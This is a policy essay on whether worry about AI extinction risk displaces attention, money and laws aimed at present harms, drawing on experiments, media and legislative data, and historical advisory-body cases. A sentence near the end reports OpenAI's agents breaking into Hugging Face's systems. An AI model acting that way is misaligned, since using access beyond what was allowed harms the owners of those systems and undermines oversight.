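Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, which pays research participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

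Participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely these were within ten years (likelihood) and how much they would matter (impact).

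Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising the capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms. The table compares people who read the headlines with the control group. Each p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

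| Rating of present harms | First experiment to measure it | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The 0.42-point drop in May is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments, but it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in June with a larger sample. The June results are also fairly precise, and their uncorrected p-values imply that the headlines probably did not lower the likelihood or impact rating by more than about 0.2 points out of ten. The rise in February favours the opposite prediction, but it too shrank in June.

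Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Campaigners have encountered the same attitude. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Because messages about extinction persuade so few people, they are unlikely to distract much of the public from present harms.

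### Why ministers may behave differently

A survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a minister has limited officials, panel seats and parliamentary time. Reading five headlines once is also very different from meeting the same few advisers for years. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes's conclusion that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

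Preparations for the 2023 Bletchley summit are a plausible case of such competition. Shortly before Britain's ethics board closed, its members feared losing staff to the summit. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers from frontier AI, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they weren't minimising bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That division is reasonable for a two-day meeting, but it displaces action on present harms if those other processes then get less time and fewer staff than they would have had without the summit.

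### Searches, news and speeches

Fears of extinction from AI reached a wide public in spring 2023, but interest in present harms mostly did not fall afterwards. Google searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation and searches for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

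ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so these rises do not show that fear of extinction helped. A simple statistical model that allows for this general interest gives mixed results. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, but searches about copyright fell by the same amount. For most other subjects, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The model also assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so many product launches and lawsuits.

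In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries. They used a language model to identify articles that reported harm and sort the harms into seven categories. In the American articles, 37% covered economic, social or environmental harm, 31% malicious use, 20% discrimination or toxic content, and 20% the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That last category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as loss of control, so loss of control must have received less than 20%. Catastrophe did not dominate the news, but the study does not track the shares over time, so it cannot show whether one subject displaced another.

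Right-wing American outlets covered discrimination in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% for left-wing outlets. Some of these articles were about AI models that allegedly favoured left-wing views, so coverage of "bias" can grow without helping the people ethics researchers usually have in mind. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) followed a debate in Sweden over time and found more emphasis on short-term risks after the release of ChatGPT and little discussion of long-term ones.

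British politicians often raise both kinds of harm together. In a 2023 debate on data protection, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the open letter on pausing AI, which warned about powerful future models, to support a general rule that companies should have to show their systems are safe (quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). In a Commons debate in December 2025, one speaker asked for protection from "both immediate and long-term harms" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). A month later, Baroness Cass told the Lords that she shared a colleague's concern about chatbots and children but worried even more about superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

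Cass's speech fits both predictions, because she cared about both dangers and still put one first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee ranked them the other way, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. On the other side, Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes a campaign by the group ControlAI, led by the Labour peer Luciana Berger, that has been winning over politicians in London. These few speeches and campaigns are little evidence of how Parliament divides its time.

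American state governments offer more systematic evidence. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from state AI committees with the research literature. By then, 31 states had set up committees and 18 of these had published reports. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports. None discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, while 48% of the research papers did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the papers but only 13% or 16% of the reports (the study gives both figures). Catastrophic risk was not distracting these committees from present harms.

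### Where the money went

Safety and ethics researchers mostly rely on different donors, so a grant to one community seldom comes directly out of the other's budget. Two large funders of ethics groups also gave more after spring 2023. The Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation increased its grant to AI for the People from $200,000 to $350,000 over two years.

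A few grants from two foundations are a small sample, and foundations often take months to decide, so some of these grants may have been under consideration before the extinction statement. But ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, later made a larger commitment by launching Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes it as a five-year programme. It covers the arts, education, work, democracy and security, so only part of the money will pay for what ethics researchers do.

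The money has been slow to arrive. The first round, in May 2026, allocated $8 million to named organisations and $10 million to an open call (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). That is about half of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Redwood Research. Recipients include TechEquity, which will receive $500,000 to hold technology companies to account (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*).

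Safety organisations can draw on much larger gifts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million, which is more than all ten foundations promised over five years. This inequality is large, but it is displacement only if the donors would otherwise have funded work on present harms. Someone who gives to prevent extinction might have funded work on pandemics instead.

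Displacement is more likely in public budgets, because the same finance ministry pays for both kinds of work. A good way to test this would be to track a department's spending on discrimination, privacy and frontier models over several years and check whether officials moved staff or money from one to another.

### Seven measures compared

If fear of catastrophe displaced laws on present harms, we would expect legislators to have started neglecting those harms after spring 2023. The table lists prominent American and European measures in the order they were issued or passed.

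| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic harms | Status (late 2026 unless dated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Discrimination, privacy, unsafe systems, lack of explanation or human review | Not a separate subject | Never binding |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Discrimination, fraud, privacy, effects on workers | Weapons, cyberattacks, reports on the most powerful models | Revoked in January 2025 |
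| EU AI Act, 2024 | Banned practices, duties for high-risk uses | Duties for models with systemic risk | In force, with high-risk duties postponed |
| Colorado's AI law, May 2024 | Discrimination in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | None | At the end of 2025, due to start in June 2026 after a postponement |
| California's SB 1047, August 2024 | None directly | Mass casualties or very costly damage from the largest models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
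| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 | None directly | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Signed in December 2025, then due to start in January 2027 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | None directly | Safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | In force since January 2026 |

The executive order is the clearest evidence against displacement. Biden signed it five months after the extinction statement, and it covered both present harms and catastrophic risks at length. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that emphasis on hypothetical dangers shifts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Colorado passed its discrimination law a year after the statement. Three months later, California's legislature passed the most ambitious bill on catastrophic risk, but Governor Newsom vetoed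 it.

The later entries in the table seem to give the distraction argument more support. The two state laws from 2025 concern the largest developers and catastrophic harm, while Colorado's legislators had postponed their law before it could take effect. However, the table includes only seven well-known measures, which cannot represent the more than 131 laws on AI that Migineishvili and colleagues report states had enacted by 2024. They also cite research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws.

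A simpler difference between these laws is who has to obey them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a few very large companies and mainly require them to write plans and report incidents. A discrimination law can affect every employer, bank and landlord that uses an automated system, so many more businesses are likely to oppose it. Laws on catastrophic risk could therefore advance while laws on discrimination stalled, even if attention to catastrophic risk had not distracted anyone from discrimination.

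### The EU's 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, is a good test because legislators delayed protection against some present harms and added protection against another. It began in a package the European Commission published on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Members of the European Parliament gave their final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

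The delay covers many of the uses that ethics researchers study most. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the delayed uses. Duties for these systems now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules start in August 2028, a year later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended text, notes that legislators did not roll back anything already in force. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so they still apply. Companies must therefore assess whether their most capable models could escape control, but the high-risk duties will not protect job applicants until December 2027.

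This pattern fits the distraction argument, but the people who asked for the delay had other reasons. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the rules on both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, so they were not trying to move attention from one to the other. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the official aims as simplifying the Act, reducing the burden of regulation and dealing with problems in carrying it out. The problems were real, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models may have avoided the delay mainly because they had started earlier and depended on a code of practice that was already complete.

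The amendment also addressed a concern of ethics researchers. It widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Developers often need to know people's ethnicity or health to find out whether a system treats them unfairly, and data protection law can make that difficult.

The ban on "nudification" apps has a much clearer champion. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the amendment through Parliament, told Irish Legal News that he had made sure the issue was included. The ban covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and a second ban covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide company turnover, whichever is higher. Both bans took effect on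 2 December.

McNamara may overstate his own role, and a scandal had probably made the ban easier to pass. In a speech included in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British MP Anneliese Dodds said that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced more than 3 million sexualised images. She complained that the AI Security Institute's tests of models before release had not prevented this. Earlier in the exchange, the minister had told MPs that regulations already applied to AI systems in use and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots.

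Dodds's complaint shows that a government can test models for catastrophic risk and still miss a very common abuse. But the gap in British law existed before the institute did. Another MP called deepfake pornography a "glaring omission" from the Online Safety Act 2023, and ministers had introduced that bill in March 2022, a year before the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news.

The nudification ban counts against the strong form of the distraction argument, since legislators created a new protection against a present harm while concern about loss of control was growing. It also gives little support to the opposite prediction, because McNamara argued from the humiliation of real victims, not from a wider fear of AI. The ban was easier to adopt than the high-risk duties because anyone can understand the harm, no committee has to write a standard for measuring it, and few large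 companies would want to defend the product in public.

### Lobbying, competition and changes of government

Company lobbying is a plausible explanation for the postponement, and companies have had ample access to policymakers elsewhere. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classes ten of sixteen participants as technology industry representatives, but also reports that 21 people testified. Migineishvili and colleagues report that 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's AI committee came from industry and three from civic groups.

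Access does not guarantee influence, and Europe did not pause its rules for general-purpose models when companies wanted it to. Companies can also be expected to lobby against any expensive duty, whether it addresses catastrophic risk or present harms. This would explain why a strict bill on catastrophic risk failed in California and why Colorado postponed a strict law on discrimination.

Economic competition gives politicians a reason to avoid strict rules even when no lobbyist asks them to. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55% were to support or invest in AI and 22% were to regulate or restrict it. Governing parties favoured support more than opposition parties did. This suggests that people who want stricter rules on present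 harms are competing mainly with people who want faster growth, though the study does not measure talk of catastrophe.

In the Senate hearings that Leach studied, subcommittee chair Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said a pause was not going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. Other speakers argued that America should protect innovation and avoid China's approach to regulation. Fear of catastrophe did not overcome these arguments, so it is unlikely to be the main reason Congress did little about discrimination.

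The change of government best explains the end of Executive Order 14110, because Trump's administration presented Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation. The order's protections against discrimination and its reporting rules for powerful models ended together. Trump's officials later proposed withholding federal money from states that restricted AI during a ten-year moratorium. Congress rejected the proposal, which also covered laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Safety testing later fared better in Washington than work on fairness, but the officials in charge had their own objections to fairness research.

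Elections explain less in Brussels, where Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025. Between the two proposals, companies began to complain about specific duties and deadlines, the standards fell behind schedule, and European leaders became more worried about competing with the United States and China.

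## What earlier technologies show about who sits on advisory bodies

It is hard to tell how much a panel's membership affects AI policy, because lobbying, elections and economic competition also affect it. Most AI panels are also too new for anyone to compare their advice with what happened later. Four older American disputes, over recombinant DNA, human genetic engineering, nanotechnology and environmental regulation, have records long enough to check what the government did next. In each, people fought over who could advise the government or what the advisers could discuss.

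### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg presented the idea at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. The students argued until midnight about ethics and the engineering of human beings, although Berg would rather have discussed health hazards.

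Berg dropped the experiment, and in 1974 he chaired a committee that asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of work until an international meeting could discuss the risks. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and dealt mainly with the hazards Berg had wanted to discuss. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The organizers had invited people who did such research or were thinking of doing it, experts on its dangers, and others whom the session chairs chose. Berg settled the final list himself, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who in 1975 became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research.

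Ethical and legal concerns were one of five subjects on the programme, but the lawyers had little more than one evening. They told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say, and frightened them by describing who might sue.

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. One of them, David Baltimore, said in his opening remarks that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One of the meeting's working groups wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this out. Cobb found no sign that they had invited Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons.

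Other critics were absent partly by choice. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included several molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The participants never formally discussed the letter. No member of the group attended, and one later said in an interview that being the only left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

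Only four or five people voted against the final statement, which matched the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. A new NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH replaced these with detailed guidelines that set four levels of containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists could reach into only through built-in gloves.

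The DNA committee began with 14 members, all scientists, and in 1976 added a professor of government and a bioethicist at its own suggestion (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). In December 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment, public health or similar subjects (Talbot). Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had asked for more lay members, including a lay chairman, and Berg was among the scientists who protested that laymen would not understand the science (National Library of Medicine, *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*).

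The rules became much looser over the next three years. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the NIH relaxed containment in January and November 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. Baltimore and a colleague wanted to go further and make the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a milder proposal that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

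New evidence explains the loosening of the rules better than the arrival of outsiders does. The NIH issued the first substantially looser guidelines on 22 December 1978, a week before the 14 new members joined, and the old committee had begun drafting them in the spring of 1977. In June 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, adds in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that other industrial countries seem to have relaxed their rules at roughly the same time.

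In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the more hazardous recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The board accepted the scientists' framing of the problem, which may be why its conclusion was so close to theirs.

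Adding outsiders may have had more effect on who stayed in charge. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have taken control away from the NIH. Walters thinks politicians let the larger committee carry on because it came to look broadly representative of public opinion. Fredrickson had accepted the lay members reluctantly, but came to support the change when he saw that it eased political tension. Ministers hope to gain this kind of legitimacy from a mixed panel. Yet the main bills had stalled before the new members arrived, so even here their influence is uncertain. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright compares America with Britain and offers a different kind of explanation, which focuses on struggles among corporations, scientists and other interests over who would control the technology.

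The wider membership also did not reopen the subject of biological weapons, which the organisers had closed at Asilomar. In June 1982 the committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for such weapons to its guidelines, on the grounds that the 1972 treaty already banned it. By then the Soviet Union had been running a secret programme of this kind for years. An American research committee could hardly have stopped it, whoever its members were.

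### Theologians, bioethicists and government commissions

The argument about ethics that Berg avoided in Sicily continued elsewhere, and over the next two decades different people came to lead it. In *Playing God?*, the sociologist Evans (2002) describes how theologians lost influence over the debate on human genetic engineering to a new profession, bioethics. Evans analysed literature from 1958 to 1995, studied the texts of a government commission and a United Methodist Church commission, and drew on interviews.

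Evans distinguishes "thick" from "thin" debate. Suppose parents could choose their child's height. In a thick debate, people would ask what having a child is for and whether designing one changes what parents owe it. In a thin debate, they would take the aims for granted and ask whether the procedure was safe and the parents had given informed consent. He argues that the public debate became thinner just as the technology made the thick questions more pressing.

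He explains this by who paid for the discussion and whom it had to satisfy. Theologians drew their money and legitimacy largely from churches and other voluntary bodies. Government commissions then took over, and an official who has to justify a decision to citizens of every religion and none will find a short list of agreed principles more useful than an argument about the purpose of human life. In an early summary of the research in *Playing God?*, Evans reports that secular styles of argument also became marginal, including the view that some acts are wrong whatever their benefits. Metzinger's "red lines" for AI were an argument of this sort, and they too disappeared from the text of an official expert group.

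The President's Commission on bioethics is Evans's main example of the change. In 1980 the leaders of three national religious organisations wrote to President Carter to warn about genetic engineering. The commission took up the subject and published *Splicing Life* in November 1982. According to Walters, the commissioners tried in the report to make the dangers seem less dramatic by comparing gene therapy with ordinary drugs. The DNA committee then began reviewing proposed gene therapy experiments one at a time, using written points that a working group under Walters had drawn up. Scientists carried out the first authorised experiment in 1990.

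If Evans is right, people got seats on these bodies mostly because they could supply the kind of argument officials needed. Replacing a few bioethicists with theologians would then have changed little, because the theologians would have had to argue the same way to be useful.

Ritola, reviewing the book in *Playing God?*, notes that Evans rejects two of the other possible explanations. One is that the debate became more democratic, which would have forced a more varied public to find a common language. The other is a long historical trend, for which no particular commission would be responsible. Evans has to show that the commissions had an effect of their own, which is hard to do from one country's history because America was becoming more religiously diverse over the same period.

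The two professions also overlapped. James Childress, who took part in a symposium on the book (Berkman, Hauerwas and colleagues, 2004, in *Playing God?*), trained in religious ethics and co-wrote the textbook that made four principles the standard vocabulary of bioethics. Some theologians gained a place on government bodies by learning to argue differently. One can also defend thin debate on its merits, since many citizens would object to a state commission that told them what children are for. Walters regards the DNA committee's early work, including its reviews of gene therapy, as an excellent model for introducing a new technology responsibly, although he had helped to run the system he was judging.

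President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics is a later and better test. In 2001 Bush chose Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who had been writing about the social consequences of the new biology since 1971, to lead it. Its members discussed human dignity and the proper aims of medicine at length, so a president who wants a thick debate can appoint people to hold one. But President Obama closed the council in 2009 and replaced it with a commission meant to offer practical policy options, as Evans would have predicted.

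### The dispute over nanotechnology

In nanotechnology, established scientists pushed out the people who warned of extreme danger. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the field in 1986 with a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He expected enormous benefits but warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control. By 2000, chemists, physicists and companies were using the word "nanotechnology" for more modest work on very small structures, such as making stain-resistant fabric, and they did not want the public to associate it with runaway machines.

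The best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. *Chemical & Engineering News* published his exchange of open letters with Drexler on 1 December 2003. Smalley argued that no mechanical arm could control the many atoms involved in a chemical reaction. Drexler replied that living cells already contain molecular machines that build according to instructions. Smalley also made an accusation unrelated to the chemistry, that Drexler and his supporters were frightening children.

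Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, examine the exchange as a contest over what counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for it, with money, legislation and public support at stake. They stress that it appeared in a trade magazine, which they class as "para-scientific" media, between research journals and the general press. Both men could address working chemists and policymakers there without first persuading a journal's referees. In Gieryn's terms, Smalley was trying to exclude a rival who claimed the same title.

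Congress passed a nanotechnology act in November, and President Bush signed it on 3 December, two days after the letters appeared. Drexler's supporters had hoped for an official study of molecular manufacturing, meaning his programmable machines. The U.S. Code instead calls for the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the government, to determine the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". This term normally refers to molecules that arrange themselves, as they do when a crystal forms. Within days, Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) complained that the wording ruled out any study of molecular manufacturing and so might leave the country to be taken by surprise.

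The narrower remit excluded molecular manufacturing, but it evidently did not stop the council's experts from discussing the subject, though it may have affected how much attention they gave it. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reported that the council called for experiments to test the idea. Drexler had co-founded the institute, so it had every reason to emphasise the good news, but it also relayed the less welcome finding that nobody had yet shown self-assembly could make complex devices.

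It is harder to say whether the exclusion changed policy. Federal money went mostly to the kind of nanotechnology that Smalley's side did, but Smalley may have been right about the chemistry, in which case well-informed officials would have made the same choice after giving Drexler a full hearing. The New Atlantis (2004) objected that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in a dozen years, though nobody had built one of his proposed machines either. The magazine also claimed that lawmakers thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while the industry's aims were much more modest. Granqvist and Laurila, whose study covers the American field from 1986 to 2005, argue that scientists had gained from popular enthusiasm for such ideas, which made it harder for them to keep outsiders from interfering later.

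### The environmental agency's ban on grant holders

Unlike the governments in these cases, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed its advisers by rule and then had to defend the rule in court. On 31 October 2017 its administrator, Scott Pruitt, announced that nobody who currently held an EPA research grant could sit on any of its advisory committees.

Pruitt framed the ban as a way to prevent conflicts of interest, since a scientist who depends on the agency's money might hesitate to annoy it. That worry is reasonable, but the ban mainly affected university researchers, who often rely on public grants, and Pruitt did not exclude people who worked for the companies the agency regulated. AIP's *EPA Advisory Panel Changes Split Science Committee* reports that at a 2019 congressional hearing, the Republican Ralph Norman argued that a panel with over three-quarters of its members from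 one group was not balanced. Thomas Burke, a former EPA science adviser, replied that Norman was confusing two kinds of body. Burke said that people with a stake in a policy should comment on it, but that a scientific review needs the right disciplines.

Much of the dispute was about whether to count academics as one interest among several or as the people who know the subject. The European Union makes a similar distinction between its scientific panel on AI and its advisory forum.

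The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of university researchers on important EPA committees fell sharply during the Trump administration's first 15 months, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) adds that people with ties to regulated industries replaced many of them. The clinic had filed briefs against the ban, but journalists also reported some of these replacements. The ban cannot explain the whole fall, because Pruitt announced it about nine months into that period. It formally covered all 22 committees, but E&E News' *Uneven enforcement follows Pruitt edict on science panels* (2018) found that officials had concentrated enforcement on two of them, the Science Advisory Board and the committee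 on clean air.

The EPA won the first court cases over its ban on grant holders serving on its advisory committees. One judge held that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had only an "abstract concern" about scientific integrity and had not shown that the ban harmed it (Jackson Kelly's *Courts Reject Challenges to Directive Prohibiting EPA Grant Recipients*). In 2020 the agency began to lose. Protect Democracy's *EPA Drops Unlawful "Expert Ban"*, which gives the plaintiffs' side, describes a case in which a court accepted as plausible their claim that the ban skewed committees towards industry. In February of that year a federal judge in New York ruled that the EPA had broken the law on administrative procedure. The agency had let grant holders serve for years, and it gave no reasoned explanation for the change (Legal Planet's *A Small Bit of Good News for the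 Role of Science and Expertise*, 2020).

The judge cancelled the ban on 15 April, finding the agency's failings "serious" (National Law Review, *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*). In June the EPA decided not to appeal, which left the policy "legally dead for now" (Reilly 2020, *EPA gives up on barring grantees from science advisory panels*). The plaintiffs had won because the EPA had not properly explained the ban, so a future administrator who did explain it might be able to impose a similar one. The ruling did not give anyone their seat back, and the EPA pointed out that the decision had no effect on who was then serving. A government that wants different advisers may be willing to lose in court after two and a half years.

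A separate decision provides some evidence that different members gave different advice. In 2018 the agency disbanded a specialist panel on fine particles, a form of air pollution. Former members met on their own the next year and recommended a stricter limit, while most of the official clean air committee favoured keeping the existing annual limit. The agency kept it in December 2020. The two groups had looked at much the same research, so the choice of advisers probably affected the advice. Whether it affected the limit is much less clear, because an administration that wanted to avoid stricter rules might have kept the old limit anyway and had more trouble defending it.

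### How far the comparisons go

| Case | Did membership change policy? | Similarity to AI | Difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Probably not the research rules, but it may have helped the NIH keep control | Researchers raised the alarm about their own work and decided which dangers to discuss | Most of the research depended on federal grants, so the NIH could enforce rules without a law |
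| Bioethics commissions | Officials' needs seem to have shaped both the arguments and the membership | Questions that fit a standard procedure get into official rules more easily than questions about purpose | Many AI ethics researchers already measure harms in ways an engineer can use |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear, since the excluded side may have been wrong | Critics called a warning about future machines speculative | Safety researchers can experiment on existing models, and AI companies employ many of them |
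| EPA grant ban | It probably changed some advice, with an uncertain effect on decisions | A rule about conflicts of interest can remove one community and spare another | The EPA can regulate, whereas most AI safety institutes cannot |

The nanotechnology case suggests that governments do not naturally favour dramatic warnings. Drexler, who later worked on AI safety at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had a striking story and a popular following, but he lost to people with laboratories, a Nobel Prize and industrial support. AI safety researchers were in a similar position until companies built powerful models and began hiring them. Their access to laboratories and company executives may have done more to increase their influence in 2023 than the scale of the danger they described.

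AI differs from recombinant DNA, the most tempting comparison, in two ways. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research, wrote rules and were later able to relax them safely because researchers soon had good evidence that the standard laboratory strain was harmless. Some of the recent evidence on AI suggests that it can be harmful, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Companies also pay for most frontier AI research, so a government cannot control it by attaching conditions to grants. In the 1970s nearly all the important recombinant DNA work was in universities, and a few firms followed the NIH's guidelines voluntarily.

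The EPA case is the most practical one for AI because it shows that a ban on conflicts of interest can be a way of choosing between communities. A government that barred anyone with effective altruist funding would lose many safety researchers and few ethics researchers. If it barred employees of AI companies, as the European Union does on its scientific panel, it would lose some of the people with the most experience of frontier models. Either rule might be justified, but a government should work out whom it would exclude before adopting it. The EPA apparently never did this in public.

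These four cases probably exaggerate how much membership matters, because they are not a random sample. All are American, and people have studied them because they were contested. Committees rarely attract historians or lawsuits when nobody disputes their membership and officials ignore their advice. Cobb calls Asilomar one of the most intensely studied moments in twentieth-century biology, and attributes much of its renown to the impression that the participants overcame their differences. If the vote had failed, fewer people might now cite it as a model. Participants also wrote many of the accounts. Fredrickson and Walters helped to run the DNA committee, and environmental lawyers and Drexler's allies wrote some of the others.

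Hindsight distorts the cases too. Fredrickson argued that nobody should judge Asilomar by the lack of later accidents, because the scientists of 1975 could not have known there would be none. A fairer study would start from a complete list of committees instead of the famous ones. The EPA's patchy enforcement would let researchers do this on a small scale, by comparing the committees that lost their grant holders with those that kept them. They could check whether the committees' advice diverged after October 2017 and whether the agency followed it more or less often.
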